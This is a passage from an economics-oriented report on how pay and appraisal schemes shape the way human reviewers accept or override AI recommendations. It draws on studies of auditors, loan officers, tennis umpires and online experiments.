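Concern for reputation can also push people to disagree with the AI, because an employer has little reason to keep a reviewer who always agrees with it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how this can lead rational people to reject advice they know is better than their own judgment.

In Weitzner's model, workers know how skilled they are but their manager doesn't. Suppose half the workers are strong and right 90% of the time, the other half are weak and right 70% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The employer would like strong workers to use their own judgment and weak ones to follow the AI, which would make 85% of decisions right. But if only strong workers overrode the AI, a single override would prove that a worker was strong, so every weak worker would want to make one.

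As weak workers begin to override, overriding becomes weaker evidence of skill. The process stops when a weak worker who disagrees with the AI does equally well by following or overriding it. With these numbers, weak workers override about 80% of the time when they disagree, although only 37% of those overrides are right. Overall accuracy falls to 81%, barely above the AI's. Weitzner gives an example in which accuracy falls to 58.5%, below the AI's 60%.

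The table shows how onlookers' estimates of ability change in this example and in the earlier one about investment managers. Both start at 50%.

| What happened | Investment managers | Weitzner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and was right | 65% | 54% |
| Agreed and was wrong | 46% | 19% |
| Disagreed and was right | 53% | 61% |
| Disagreed and was wrong | 13% | 29% |

In the herding model, agreeing is better for the investment manager's reputation whether the decision turns out right or wrong. In Weitzner's model, disagreeing is better in both cases, and weak workers follow the AI only because it is right more often than they are. The models differ because onlookers expect able investment managers to see the same thing as each other, but expect strong workers to know better than the AI. The herding model therefore seems to fit reviewers who read the same file as the AI, and Weitzner's seems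 to fit reviewers hired for information or judgment that the AI lacks.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) found, in an experiment with 220 people, that people use AI less when someone else will look at how they used it, even if no money or job depends on what that person thinks. Participants categorized 50 blurred pictures. After each answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. They could earn $5 if a randomly chosen answer was correct. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won, but half knew in advance that the host would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

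When the AI disagreed with them, people in the ordinary group switched to its answer 79% of the time. Those who expected the comparison switched about 72% of the time, and their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% in the ordinary group. They didn't spend significantly longer deciding. In an exploratory analysis, the effect came mainly from participants who weren't white, and white participants showed no response.

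In Almog's second experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online labour platform competed for longer contracts. They relied less on the AI when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they used it. By the study's measure, this visibility eliminated one in four of the cases where a person and the AI together would have done better than the AI alone. Workers feared that relying on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment.

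An employer could respond by hiding the AI's answers from the people who appraise reviewers. Weitzner considers this but points out that the staff who maintain the AI will want to compare its answers with the workers' decisions. An employer that hid the answers from everyone also couldn't learn which overrides had helped.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, suggest hiding the AI's reasons instead. Experts find it less embarrassing to be corrected by an AI that noticed a contract clause they had missed than by one that understood the clause better. If the AI gives no reasons, the expert can't tell which happened, so following it carries less stigma and even able experts do so more often. This result comes from a theoretical model and conflicts with the lending experiment described earlier, in which loan officers made better overrides when they could see the main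 factors behind a recommendation. Hiding the reasons may help reviewers who resist good advice, but it makes bad advice harder to recognise.

### Tennis umpires and public correction

Professional tennis shows how people respond when a machine can correct them in public. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed where the Hawk-Eye camera system had located the ball. Unlike claims staff, officials make their call before they see the system's answer. But researchers have an unusually good record of who was right, because Hawk-Eye tracked the balls at some tournaments before challenges began.

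Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them, and found that officials called close balls "in" more often in matches with challenges. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed equally close inside the line, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

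Officials moved towards wrong "in" calls, probably because these are less awkward to correct. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call, the reversal usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so after reversing it the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. The frequency of corrections can't explain the change, because challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls.

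After a reversal during a match, officials also became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on close balls. They adjusted more after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call. Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the overall error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, but this could be due to chance.

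The tournaments didn't adopt challenges at random. When the researchers looked only at tournaments with data from both periods, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. They also can't separate embarrassment from other motives, such as avoiding a dispute. But the study illustrates a risk for any employer that tracks only total accuracy. Insurance reviewers could keep the same error rate while making fewer of the mistakes that get them in trouble and more of those that harm patients.

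### Safe advice and visible failure

Some choices protect a reputation because nobody finds out how the alternative would have turned out. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a safe or a risky option. If the organisation takes the risky option, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and the expert's reputation rises or falls. The safe option reveals nothing about the expert's ability, so their reputation stays the same.

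With no bonus, the expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is greater than L / (G + L), where G is the value of the reputation gained by success and L the value of the reputation lost by failure. If L is three times G, the expert has to be more than 75% sure of success. Lukyanov and Vlasova also find that experts become more cautious as their standing rises, provided that L rises relative to G. Under that condition, an employer that leaves overrides to its most senior staff may get fewer overrides.

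The paper isn't about AI, but it applies fairly directly where managers examine overrides and ignore acceptances, which makes accepting the AI's recommendation the safe option. In other jobs, the safe option depends on which decision produces a visible result. In lending, for example, people can see when a loan goes bad but not when an applicant was wrongly refused. Concern for reputation therefore discourages loan officers much more from approving applicants the AI rejected than from rejecting those it approved.

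### Paying for an override that fails

An employer that wants to correct this caution might offer a bonus for successful overrides. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that paying the adviser when risky advice fails can be cheaper.

Suppose an employer wants reviewers to override the AI whenever they are at least 60% sure it is wrong, and a reviewer who is exactly 60% sure needs an extra $12, on average, to take the risk. The employer could pay $20 for each successful override, because 60% of $20 is $12, or $30 for each failed one, because 40% of $30 is $12. But most overrides come from reviewers who are more than 60% sure. If 80% of overrides succeed, the success bonus costs an average of $16 per override, while the failure payment costs only $6.

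The success bonus costs more because it mostly goes to confident reviewers who would have overridden the AI anyway. The failure payment goes more often to reviewers who were close to staying silent. If a reviewer with the target confidence c needs an extra D, the failure payment is D / (1 − c). In Lukyanov and colleagues' numerical example, using the failure payment saves about 39%. They also show that the employer should never remove all the excess caution, because the last few risky recommendations it would gain are worth almost nothing and still cost money to encourage.

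As alternatives to a cash payment, Lukyanov and colleagues mention a guarantee that the adviser will keep their job or responsibilities, and an appraisal rule that records whether the decision was defensible when the adviser made it. Before closing a case, a claims reviewer could write down the evidence for an override and how sure they are. If the override later proved wrong, a second person who didn't know the outcome would judge whether the evidence had justified it. If it had, the mistake wouldn't count against the reviewer. Managers who marked reviewers down for careful checks that found nothing wrong would undo much of this protection.

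Without that test of the evidence, the scheme would be easy to abuse. If the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, a reviewer who overrides at random will fail 95% of the time and collect an average of $28.50 per override, compared with $6 for the careful reviewers in the example. The model avoids this problem because its advisers form their opinions without effort and have a stake in the result. Claims reviewers may have no such stake, and the employer can't see how much effort they make.

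Testing the evidence reduces the abuse but doesn't prevent it. A reviewer can invent a telephone call or ask a chatbot to write a convincing justification. The second person may also defer to the AI and find every failed override unjustified, or may excuse a friend. The employer can at least compare the reviewer's stated confidence with the results. Someone who claims to be 80% sure on 50 overrides should be right about 40 times. If they are right only 20 times, their written reasons are weak evidence of good judgment. A reviewer who makes 59 overrides per 1,000 claims, as in the earlier example, would need about 850 claims to make 50. The employer should apply the same test to wrong acceptances, because protecting only failed overrides would encourage reviewers to override whenever they were unsure.

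Protecting reviewers against failure is useful only if they are too cautious to begin with. Lukyanov and colleagues assume that advisers don't know their own ability, and warn that advisers who do know it may take too many risks instead. Weitzner's weak workers know they are weak and override too often, and paying them for failures would make that worse. An employer can get some idea of which problem it has by checking how often reviewers were right in the past overrides they were least sure about. If 80% of those were right, reviewers are probably keeping quiet about other errors they have noticed. If only 30% were right, and a wrong override does as much harm as a missed AI error, the employer is already getting too many overrides.

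## What auditors' and loan officers' pay shows

Long before AI, some employers paid for judgment they couldn't easily check. Accounting firms want auditors to question a client's figures even though most of the figures are right. Banks want loan officers to turn away bad borrowers, but never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers have run experiments in both professions, mostly with working auditors and loan officers. The auditing experiments concern appraisals based on how someone reached a decision, while the lending experiments mainly concern pay based on how the decision turned out.

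### Checks that find nothing

Auditors look for misstatements, figures in a company's accounts that are wrong because of error or fraud. Professional standards require them to be sceptical and to investigate "red flags", such as sales that grow while the number of customers falls. Most red flags have an innocent explanation. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2022) calls a justified check "costly skepticism" when it takes time or annoys the client and then finds no misstatement.

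Checks often end this way because misstatements are rare. An earlier version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites a study of 160 samples from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement. Extra tests also push an audit over its time budget. Firms often have to absorb the extra cost, and keeping to the budget is one of the main objective measures in an auditor's appraisal.

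In 2016, Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart showed that supervisors judge an auditor's decision to check a red flag partly by whether the check found anything. A fair supervisor would ask whether the red flag justified the check. Rating a decision by how it turned out, and not by what the person knew when making it, is called the outcome effect. The experiment involved 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, from one international firm.

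In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 89 seniors from two of the eight largest firms. All of them had appraised junior staff before, eight times on average. They read about Sam, a junior auditor who noticed that a sporting-goods division's revenue had risen by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about 20%. Sam investigated, went over budget, and learned that the division had moved some operations overseas. Half of the seniors then read that the accounts were correct, while the rest read that the overseas operation was recording revenue too early.

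The seniors then rated Sam from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations), with 0 meaning that Sam had met expectations.

| | Sam found nothing wrong | Sam found a misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 experiment, Sam kept the supervisor informed | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| 2019 experiment, no explanation in the budget file | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| 2019 experiment, explanation in the budget file | 1.67 | 3.35 |

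Sam did the same work in both versions, but finding a misstatement raised the average rating by about 1.6 points in 2019, or roughly one standard deviation. The seniors had little reason to treat the discovery as evidence of skill, because they read the same account of why Sam investigated in both versions. In ordinary work, a supervisor who can't see how well a junior investigated might fairly treat it that way.

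Brazel and colleagues tried a remedy, and the bottom row shows the result. For half of the seniors, the budget file explained the inconsistency, cited the relevant auditing standards and listed the extra tests. The researchers hoped this would remind supervisors why Sam had gone over budget, but it barely changed the ratings. In the 2016 experiment, neither closer consultation with the supervisor nor stronger support from the client's audit committee removed the effect. Schaefer and Brazel report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the effect persisted even when the supervisor had approved the check in advance.

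The seniors' other answers suggest why. When Sam found nothing, they saw less benefit in the investigation and were more inclined to call it "lost time" than a "normal cost" of an audit. The written explanation may have moved them slightly towards "normal cost", but they didn't give Sam a better rating.

Under every one of these remedies, the evaluator could still see the result. The experiments didn't test the safeguard suggested earlier for failed overrides, which is to have someone who doesn't know the result judge the decision, but it would remove the information that causes the problem.

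Sam's rating was above "met expectations" even when the accounts were correct, but it was lower than a colleague would get for a check that found a misstatement. The experiments did not test how Sam would be rated for ignoring the red flag. If Sam finished on time by ignoring it and got a rating of 2, checking might have been the worse choice. The 2019 averages were 1.65 when the check found nothing and 3.26 when it found a misstatement, so checking would improve Sam's expected rating only if it had more than a 22% chance of finding one. This calculation leaves out the risk that someone later discovers what Sam missed, but it illustrates how an appraisal can discourage checks even if it never gives a bad rating for one.

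### A surprise reward

An accounting firm could respond by giving auditors good ratings for scepticism even when it adds to the cost of an audit. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this in three experiments. The first involved 112 auditors from an international firm, and the earlier version of the paper analyses 110 of them.

The auditors imagined they were new to a client and had already done one justified check, which had gone over budget, caused friction and found nothing. Their manager then rated the work either "met expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward, or "exceeded expectations". Next they examined the client's sales, which had grown by 9% while other measures, such as the numbers of customers and employees, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%. The table shows how many auditors concluded that the sales figure needed more work.

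| Fall in the other measures | Ordinary rating for the earlier check | Reward for the earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 45% |
| 21% | 50% | 53% |
| 41% | 70% | 44% |
| All auditors | 53% | 47% |

Auditors with an ordinary rating became more sceptical as the inconsistency grew, as they should, but those with a reward did not. The rewarded auditors noticed the inconsistency just as clearly, but fewer of them planned to mention the largest one to their manager (53%, compared with 79%).

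*Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, an announcement by Brazel's university, NC State, describes the rewarded auditors as less likely to act on red flags. The raw figures support this only weakly. The overall difference is small, and the large gap in the third row is between groups of just 20 and 18 auditors. A simple comparison of the two gives a p-value of about 0.11, so chance could explain the gap.

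The case that the reward backfired depends more on the auditors' beliefs. They expected rewards for costly scepticism to be rare, so receiving one felt like good luck. The researchers call the resulting attitude "quit while you're ahead". Rewarded auditors thought that ratings like theirs would place them near the top of their peer group, at 8.7 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.9 for the others. Among auditors with the same rating, those who placed themselves higher were less likely to ask for more work. Rewarded auditors also expected the manager's next rating to be lower than they deserved. The researchers estimate that without this wish to protect a good position, 75% of the rewarded auditors would have asked for more work, instead of 47%. But they randomised only the reward, not the beliefs, so the estimate relies partly on correlations.

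The second experiment compared 36 professional auditors with 52 accounting graduate students. The auditors reacted as in the first experiment, but a reward made the students more likely to follow up on red flags. The students apparently hadn't yet learned to see such a reward as a fluke.

### Rewards that people can count on

In the third experiment, the researchers told half of the 71 accounting students that their supervisor consistently supported costly scepticism. According to NC State, this produced a larger increase in identifying and investigating red flags.

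The paper's direct evidence for consistent rewards therefore comes from students, the people least likely to distrust such rewards. The first experiment offers some indirect evidence about working auditors, some of whom reported that their own managers would reward a justified check even if it went over budget and found nothing. In the group with an ordinary rating, these auditors put their motivation to be sceptical at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the rest. They were also more likely to ask for further work. These managers may have made them more sceptical, or sceptical people may have sought out such managers.

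The earlier version of the paper also describes a survey in which 127 auditors, nearly all with experience of appraising staff, rated a case much like Sam's, where the check found nothing. Supervisors gave better ratings if they believed the partner above them would approve, and if they were used to consulting their own superiors. How sceptical they were by nature made no difference. An instruction to reward justified checks may therefore achieve little if managers' own bosses appraise them on speed.

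Employers of people who review AI recommendations would do better to routinely adjust every reviewer's workload for justified checks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the employer could take ten minutes off that day's target, whatever the check finds. Reviewers who were ahead of their targets would then gain nothing by skipping further checks. An annual prize for the best check that found nothing would probably work less well, because most reviewers would regard winning it as luck.

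### When most alarms are false

Even consistent rewards may not be enough if checks rarely find a problem. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with practising auditors in which data-analysis software raised the red flags. Auditors were less sceptical when more of the software's flags were false alarms. Consistent rewards made them significantly more sceptical, but not when the false-alarm rate was high.

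The auditors may have been right to hold back. If an investigation costs $500 and a real misstatement would do $10,000 of harm, investigating is worthwhile only when at least 5% of the flags are real. Below that, an auditor who ignores a flag with no other sign of trouble is using good judgment, and a reward for investigating it would waste money. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend adjusting the software to raise fewer false alarms as well as rewarding scepticism.

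In this experiment, a sceptical auditor was following the machine's suggestion, whereas someone reviewing an AI's output is sceptical of the machine itself. Fruitless checks could be similarly discouraging, though, which is another reason to direct reviewers to the claims that the AI marks as uncertain. In the earlier example, about 84 in 100 checks of those claims would still find nothing, but that is less discouraging than 99 in 100.

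### Paying loan officers for results

Banks can observe results more easily than accounting firms, because a borrower either repays or doesn't. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested several ways of tying loan officers' pay to repayment. They recruited about 200 officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, who made more than 14,000 decisions on real small-business loan applications.

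The applications were old, so the researchers already knew the outcomes. Each session contained six files: four loans that the borrowers had repaid on time, one that had gone bad, and one application that the original bank had refused. The officers didn't know these proportions. Cole and colleagues randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for each session. The first three columns of the table give the payment per file in rupees, when 100 rupees was worth about $2.25. The last two columns show what an officer would earn in a session by approving every file and by making no mistakes, with the refused application counted as a bad loan.

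| Pay scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Decline | Approve all six | Make no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |
| Weak performance pay | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Strong performance pay | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Loan officers paid by volume lose money when they correctly reject an application, but under strong performance pay, approving every application earns them only the fee for turning up.

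The schemes also set how cautious an officer should be. Let G be the payment for approving a good loan, B the payment for approving a bad one, and D the payment for declining. An officer who cares only about the money should approve when the chance that the loan is bad is below

(G − D) / (G − B)

That is 50% under weak performance pay and 33% under strong performance pay. The formula uses results only for approved loans, so a bank can apply it without knowing how refused applicants would have behaved. The bank pays a fixed amount, D, for declining a loan and sets D to get the caution it wants. This partly solves the problem of selective labels. The bank still can't tell a well-judged refusal from a lazy one, and if D is too high, officers will refuse everyone.

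Compared with weak performance pay, strong performance pay made officers about 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had gone bad. They approved nearly as many loans in total, and profit rose by $149 to $176 per approved loan, about 3% of the size of a typical loan. When officers had to pay 3 rupees to open each further section of a file, those on strong performance pay opened roughly one more section, on top of an average of four.

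Volume pay raised the approval rate from 71% to about 79% and reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the typical loan size. Officers on volume pay approved more of the bad loans than those on weak performance pay, but they didn't read significantly less of each file, so an employer that measured effort by how much they read would have missed the problem.

Volume pay also affected officers' opinions. Officers gave each applicant a risk rating that nobody reviewed and that didn't affect their pay, yet those on volume pay rated the same loans as safer. They may have looked less hard for warning signs, or persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were sound. A bank's loans could therefore look safer on paper just as its officers became less careful. Reviewers who earn more by accepting an AI's recommendations might likewise become sincerely more confident in them, so an employer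 shouldn't treat that confidence as independent evidence.

These were small payments in an artificial setting, but evidence from a real bank is consistent with the results. Cole and colleagues cite a 2012 study of an American bank that changed how it paid loan officers, in which Agarwal and Ben-David found that paying for volume led to more risk-taking and worse loan performance.

Pay was far from the only influence on the Indian officers. Volume pay gave them an incentive to approve all six files without reading them, but they didn't. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened about 45% more sections than one at the 25th percentile, whereas moving from weak to strong performance pay raised effort by 23%. Choosing conscientious reviewers may therefore matter more than adjusting their bonus. Avoiding incentives that discourage these reviewers may also matter. Officers from private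 banks worked harder than others to begin with, didn't respond to strong performance pay, and cut their effort sharply under volume pay.

### A bonus that comes three months later

Cole and colleagues paid most bonuses at the end of the session. A real bank would have to wait to see which loans defaulted, so in some sessions the researchers delayed the payments by 90 days. More than 90% of defaults on these loans happened within five months, which is quick for lending.

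Delaying strong performance pay by three months eliminated the extra effort seen with immediate payment. Compared with loan officers on immediate weak pay, those on strong pay opened 1.2 more sections per file when paid immediately, but about 0.5 fewer when paid three months later. The loans approved under delayed strong pay also seemed less profitable than those approved under immediate strong pay, though that difference could be due to chance.

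Ordinary impatience is hardly enough to explain this, because at an annual interest rate of 8%, a payment three months away is worth only 2% less than one today. Officers may have been short of cash or doubted that they would be paid. In a regular job they might trust their employer more, so the effect could be smaller. But they might also leave before a bonus was due, and some wrong decisions take much longer than three months to discover.

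One advantage of deferring pay is that it also weakens bad incentives. When loan officers were paid for volume, the loans they approved were more profitable if the pay was deferred than if it was immediate. A bank that insists on rewarding volume would do less damage by deferring the pay.

The researchers also tested a version of the fines discussed earlier. Some officers received 200 rupees at the start of a session and could lose it by approving bad loans. The others had little to lose by doing badly, because the researchers couldn't make anyone pay to take part. Officers who could lose the money were slightly more careful and cautious, but neither difference was statistically significant, and profits hardly changed. The sum was only about $4.50, so an employer can't tell from this result what a serious fine would do.

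These findings suggest that quick feedback is better than complete feedback for people who review AI recommendations. An insurer could wait a year for appeals and base bonuses on those, or it could have an expert redo a small random sample of claims each week and base pay on the results. The weekly sample would be noisier, but reviewers would see how their checks that week affected their pay.

### A credit score that made people work harder

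None of the Indian officers had a machine's assessment to consult. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) studies what happened when one was introduced at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends small sums to tiny businesses such as restaurants. A loan officer visits the business and estimates its sales, sometimes by counting the tables served at lunch. A committee of that officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decides whether to lend, how much and for how long.

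Committees could also avoid deciding by passing the application to a regional manager or sending the officer back for more information. Their bonus depended on the number, size and performance of the branch's loans, no matter who made the decision, so they had some reason to leave hard cases to somebody else.

In 2010, a consulting firm built a model that scored each applicant's risk of default from information already in the file. Over four months in eight branches, Paravisini and Schoar randomly assigned 1,421 applications to one of three procedures. The committee saw no score, saw the score before its discussion, or made a provisional decision before seeing the score.

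Committees failed to decide on 11% of applications when they had no score. Having a score reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. Committees with a score also spent about 45 seconds, or 16%, longer on each application, with most of the extra time going to difficult cases. By contrast, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study worked faster when they had a better AI.

Saving the committees some thinking can't be the main way the score helped, though it may have contributed. When committees had to make a provisional decision first, about three-quarters of the improvement came before they saw the score, just from knowing that it was about to appear. They almost never changed their minds after seeing it, and the whole procedure did not take significantly longer than seeing the score at the start.

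The score wasn't tied to anyone's pay, so Paravisini and Schoar conclude that it worked through some other incentive, though they can't identify which. Committee members may have worked harder because an independent score would soon make a careless decision easier to spot. They may also have been bolder because they expected to be able to cite the score in their defense if the loan went bad.

The score had no clear effect on defaults in the randomised comparison. That comparison probably understates any benefit, because committees seem to have learned to guess the score, and by the third month they were deciding just as many applications without it. Paravisini and Schoar therefore also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the branches with scores, against a usual rate of about 9.5%, and returns were higher. Both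 estimates were only borderline significant, but neither suggests that committees ignored what they knew in order to follow the score.

One reason may be that the committees couldn't just copy the score, because it estimated a risk and they still had to choose an amount and a repayment period. A reviewer whose screen shows "approve" next to an "accept" button can finish the job without thinking. An employer could imitate the Colombian arrangement by having the AI report a probability or a list of concerns, and by asking for the reviewer's provisional answer first, as Prendergast's theory also suggests.

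Basing a decision entirely on a score can do harm. Paravisini and Schoar cite research by Berg, Puri and Rocholl on a lender that paid its loan officers a piece rate and relied only on a scoring model. The officers distorted the information they entered. Someone who reviews AI recommendations and also enters the case details could do the same to get the recommendation they wanted, and the log would then show perfect agreement with the AI.

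### What carries over to AI review

The evidence for paying for results is stronger in one respect, because Cole and colleagues could compare loan officers' decisions with what had happened to the loans. They found that paying for results led to better decisions. The auditing experiments measured whether people asked for more work. That is a good sign when a red flag is severe, but it doesn't prove that they would have found more misstatements.

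However, the lending result depends heavily on how common bad files were. With two bad files in every six, strong performance pay gave an officer who made no mistakes 33 rupees more per file than one who approved everything. If only 1% of files were bad, the same scheme would give the perfect officer 1 rupee more, which is the human-AI contracting paradox again. Bad cases are also rare when people review an accurate AI, so in this respect the work is much closer to auditing than to the Indian experiment.

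Late and missing outcomes affect people who review AI recommendations in much the same way as they affect loan officers. A fixed payment for making the decision whose result stays hidden could work in insurance as well as lending, but an insurer would have to offer it for approving claims, because it rarely finds out when it has paid a claim by mistake.

Reviewers of AI output also differ from auditors in ways that should make them easier to appraise. Questioning an AI's work doesn't risk upsetting a client, as questioning a client's accounts can. Reviewers may also make dozens of short checks a day, whereas Sam's appraisal depended on a single long one. A supervisor who sees that 50 checks found six errors may find it easier to accept the other 44 as a normal part of the work. Luck also matters less over that many checks.

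The large number of cases also has a drawback, because nobody can read the reasoning behind hundreds of decisions a day. Asking reviewers to write down more of their reasoning could make them less sceptical. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Westermann and colleagues in which auditors reported that inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more sceptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so. An employer could ask for a one-line reason for each check and closely examine a small random sample of the checks.

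The employer could also use both approaches on different cases. A bonus based on quickly verified results suits claims that an AI marks as uncertain, where errors are fairly common. For other claims, the employer would do better to give reviewers time for justified checks and have someone who doesn't know the results judge whether the checks were justified.

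## Bonuses for independent work on selected cases

The most direct way to pay for judgment on uncertain cases is a bonus that reviewers earn only if they work out a case independently and get it right. They can still accept the AI's recommendation, but a correct decision then earns only the ordinary reward. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) calculated how large such a bonus should be and tested two versions of it in *When Thinking Pays Off*.

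### Accepting or solving

In their model, the reviewer knows the AI's chance of being right on a case, P_AI, and chooses between two actions. Accepting the recommendation takes no effort. Solving the case from scratch costs effort worth λ and gives the right answer with probability P_H. Either way, a correct final decision earns the reviewer γ and a wrong one costs the reviewer β. The average payoffs are

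Accept: P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β

Solve: P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ

The reviewer does at least as well by accepting when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

A reviewer who cared only about accuracy would accept when P_AI was at least P_H. The last term lowers that threshold, so the reviewer will sometimes accept a recommendation from an AI less reliable than they are. This can happen even if the reviewer is perfectly rational and knows both probabilities.

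Suppose a claims reviewer gains $1 for a right decision and loses $1 for a wrong one. Working out a claim independently gives the right answer 85% of the time but takes effort that the reviewer counts as a 40-cent loss. The reviewer will then accept any AI recommendation that is at least 65% likely to be right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting its recommendation is worth 50 cents on average and working out the claim is worth 30 cents, although working it out would prevent ten mistakes in every 100 claims.

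A bonus of θ for a correct independent answer adds P_H θ to the average payoff from solving. Setting θ = λ/P_H, here 47 cents, cancels the effort cost λ. Solving is then worth 70 cents, and the reviewer accepts only if the AI is at least 85% likely to be right.

Cancelling the whole cost of effort can go too far, though. With the full bonus, the reviewer would also solve claims on which the AI is right 84% of the time, spending $40 of effort for each mistake avoided. If a mistake does harm worth H, the bonus that makes the reviewer weigh effort against harm is

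θ = (λ/P_H)(1 − (γ + β)/H)

The reviewer needs a bonus of almost the full 47 cents when a mistake does $1,000 of harm, 24 cents when it does $4 of harm, and none when it does $2 of harm. Holstein and colleagues' formula therefore suits cases where a mistake does far more harm to the organisation than to the reviewer.

### Three pay schemes

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 American residents online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, in four bands from very low to very high. They could accept the answer or go to a second screen, which no longer showed the AI's answer, and choose a category themselves. Because of the time limit, working on one picture left less time for the others.

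The researchers chose ten pictures on which people do better than the AI, ten on which the AI does better and ten on which they do about equally well. They grouped the pictures using earlier annotators' answers and whether the AI was right. They then randomly assigned 60 participants to each of three pay schemes. Each scheme paid a £1 fee plus a bonus of up to £1.80, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer.

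| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6 pence | 3 pence | 3 pence |
| Extra for solving it independently | None | 3 pence | 6 pence, if the AI's confidence was below 50% |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct decisions | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made participants accept the AI's answer much less often, but decisions improved only with the targeted bonus.

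| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People better:** accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **People better:** correct | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| **AI better:** accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| **AI better:** correct | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| **About equal:** accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| **About equal:** correct | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

The targeted bonus helped most on the pictures where human judgment was useful. It also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer on pictures where the AI was better, yet accuracy on those pictures rose. One likely reason is that many people who clicked "solve" had already read the AI's answer and then entered it themselves.

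### Solving by copying

Participants in the flat-bonus group chose to solve a picture and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% in the targeted group and 17.3% under ordinary pay. Some of these participants must have reached the same answer honestly. People who solve nearly every picture will often agree with the AI, while those on ordinary pay probably solved mainly when they doubted it. But several participants wrote that they had chosen to solve a picture just to collect the bonus, even when they thought the AI was right.

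The number of pictures they finished also suggests copying. Holstein and colleagues set the flat bonus on the assumption that solving a picture takes 20 seconds. At that rate, someone who solved every picture would finish only 15 and earn as much as someone who accepted all 30 of the AI's answers. The flat-bonus group accepted few of the AI's answers and still finished 27 pictures on average. Either solving took much less effort than the researchers expected, or many participants weren't really solving the pictures.

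Copying also breaks the formula for the bonus. In the claims example, a reviewer who clicks "solve" and enters the AI's answer makes an average of 85 cents, compared with 70 cents for solving the claim honestly and 50 cents for accepting. Honest work pays as well as copying only if the bonus is at least

λ/(P_H − P_AI) − (γ + β)

That is $2 when the AI is right 75% of the time and $38 when it is right 84% of the time. So if reviewers can copy, the cost of effort still rises as errors become rare, even though the AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula θ = λ/P_H.

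An employer can prevent the simplest kind of copying by hiding the AI's answer on bonus cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, divided work this way at Google DeepMind, but without a bonus. Their AI checked whether 1,918 sentences written by another AI were accurate, and it was right on 87.7% of them. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of people who hadn't seen its answers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

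Reviewers can work independently and still get some help. In a second round on the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time with no assistance and 73.3% of the time when they saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. The benefit disappeared in a later round, when raters had more experience and did better unaided. Still, showing inexperienced reviewers the evidence but not the verdict can help them without giving them an answer to copy.

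### How much the targeted bonus achieved

The main figures from the picture experiment probably overstate the fall in acceptance of the AI's answers, especially for the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants who finished more pictures and to those who nearly always made the same choice, so someone who never accepted the AI's answer counted for much more than someone who accepted it half the time. A plain average of the three kinds of picture in the second table gives acceptance rates of 48%, 21% and 33%. It also removes the flat bonus's loss of accuracy and raises the targeted bonus's gain from one percentage point to about four.

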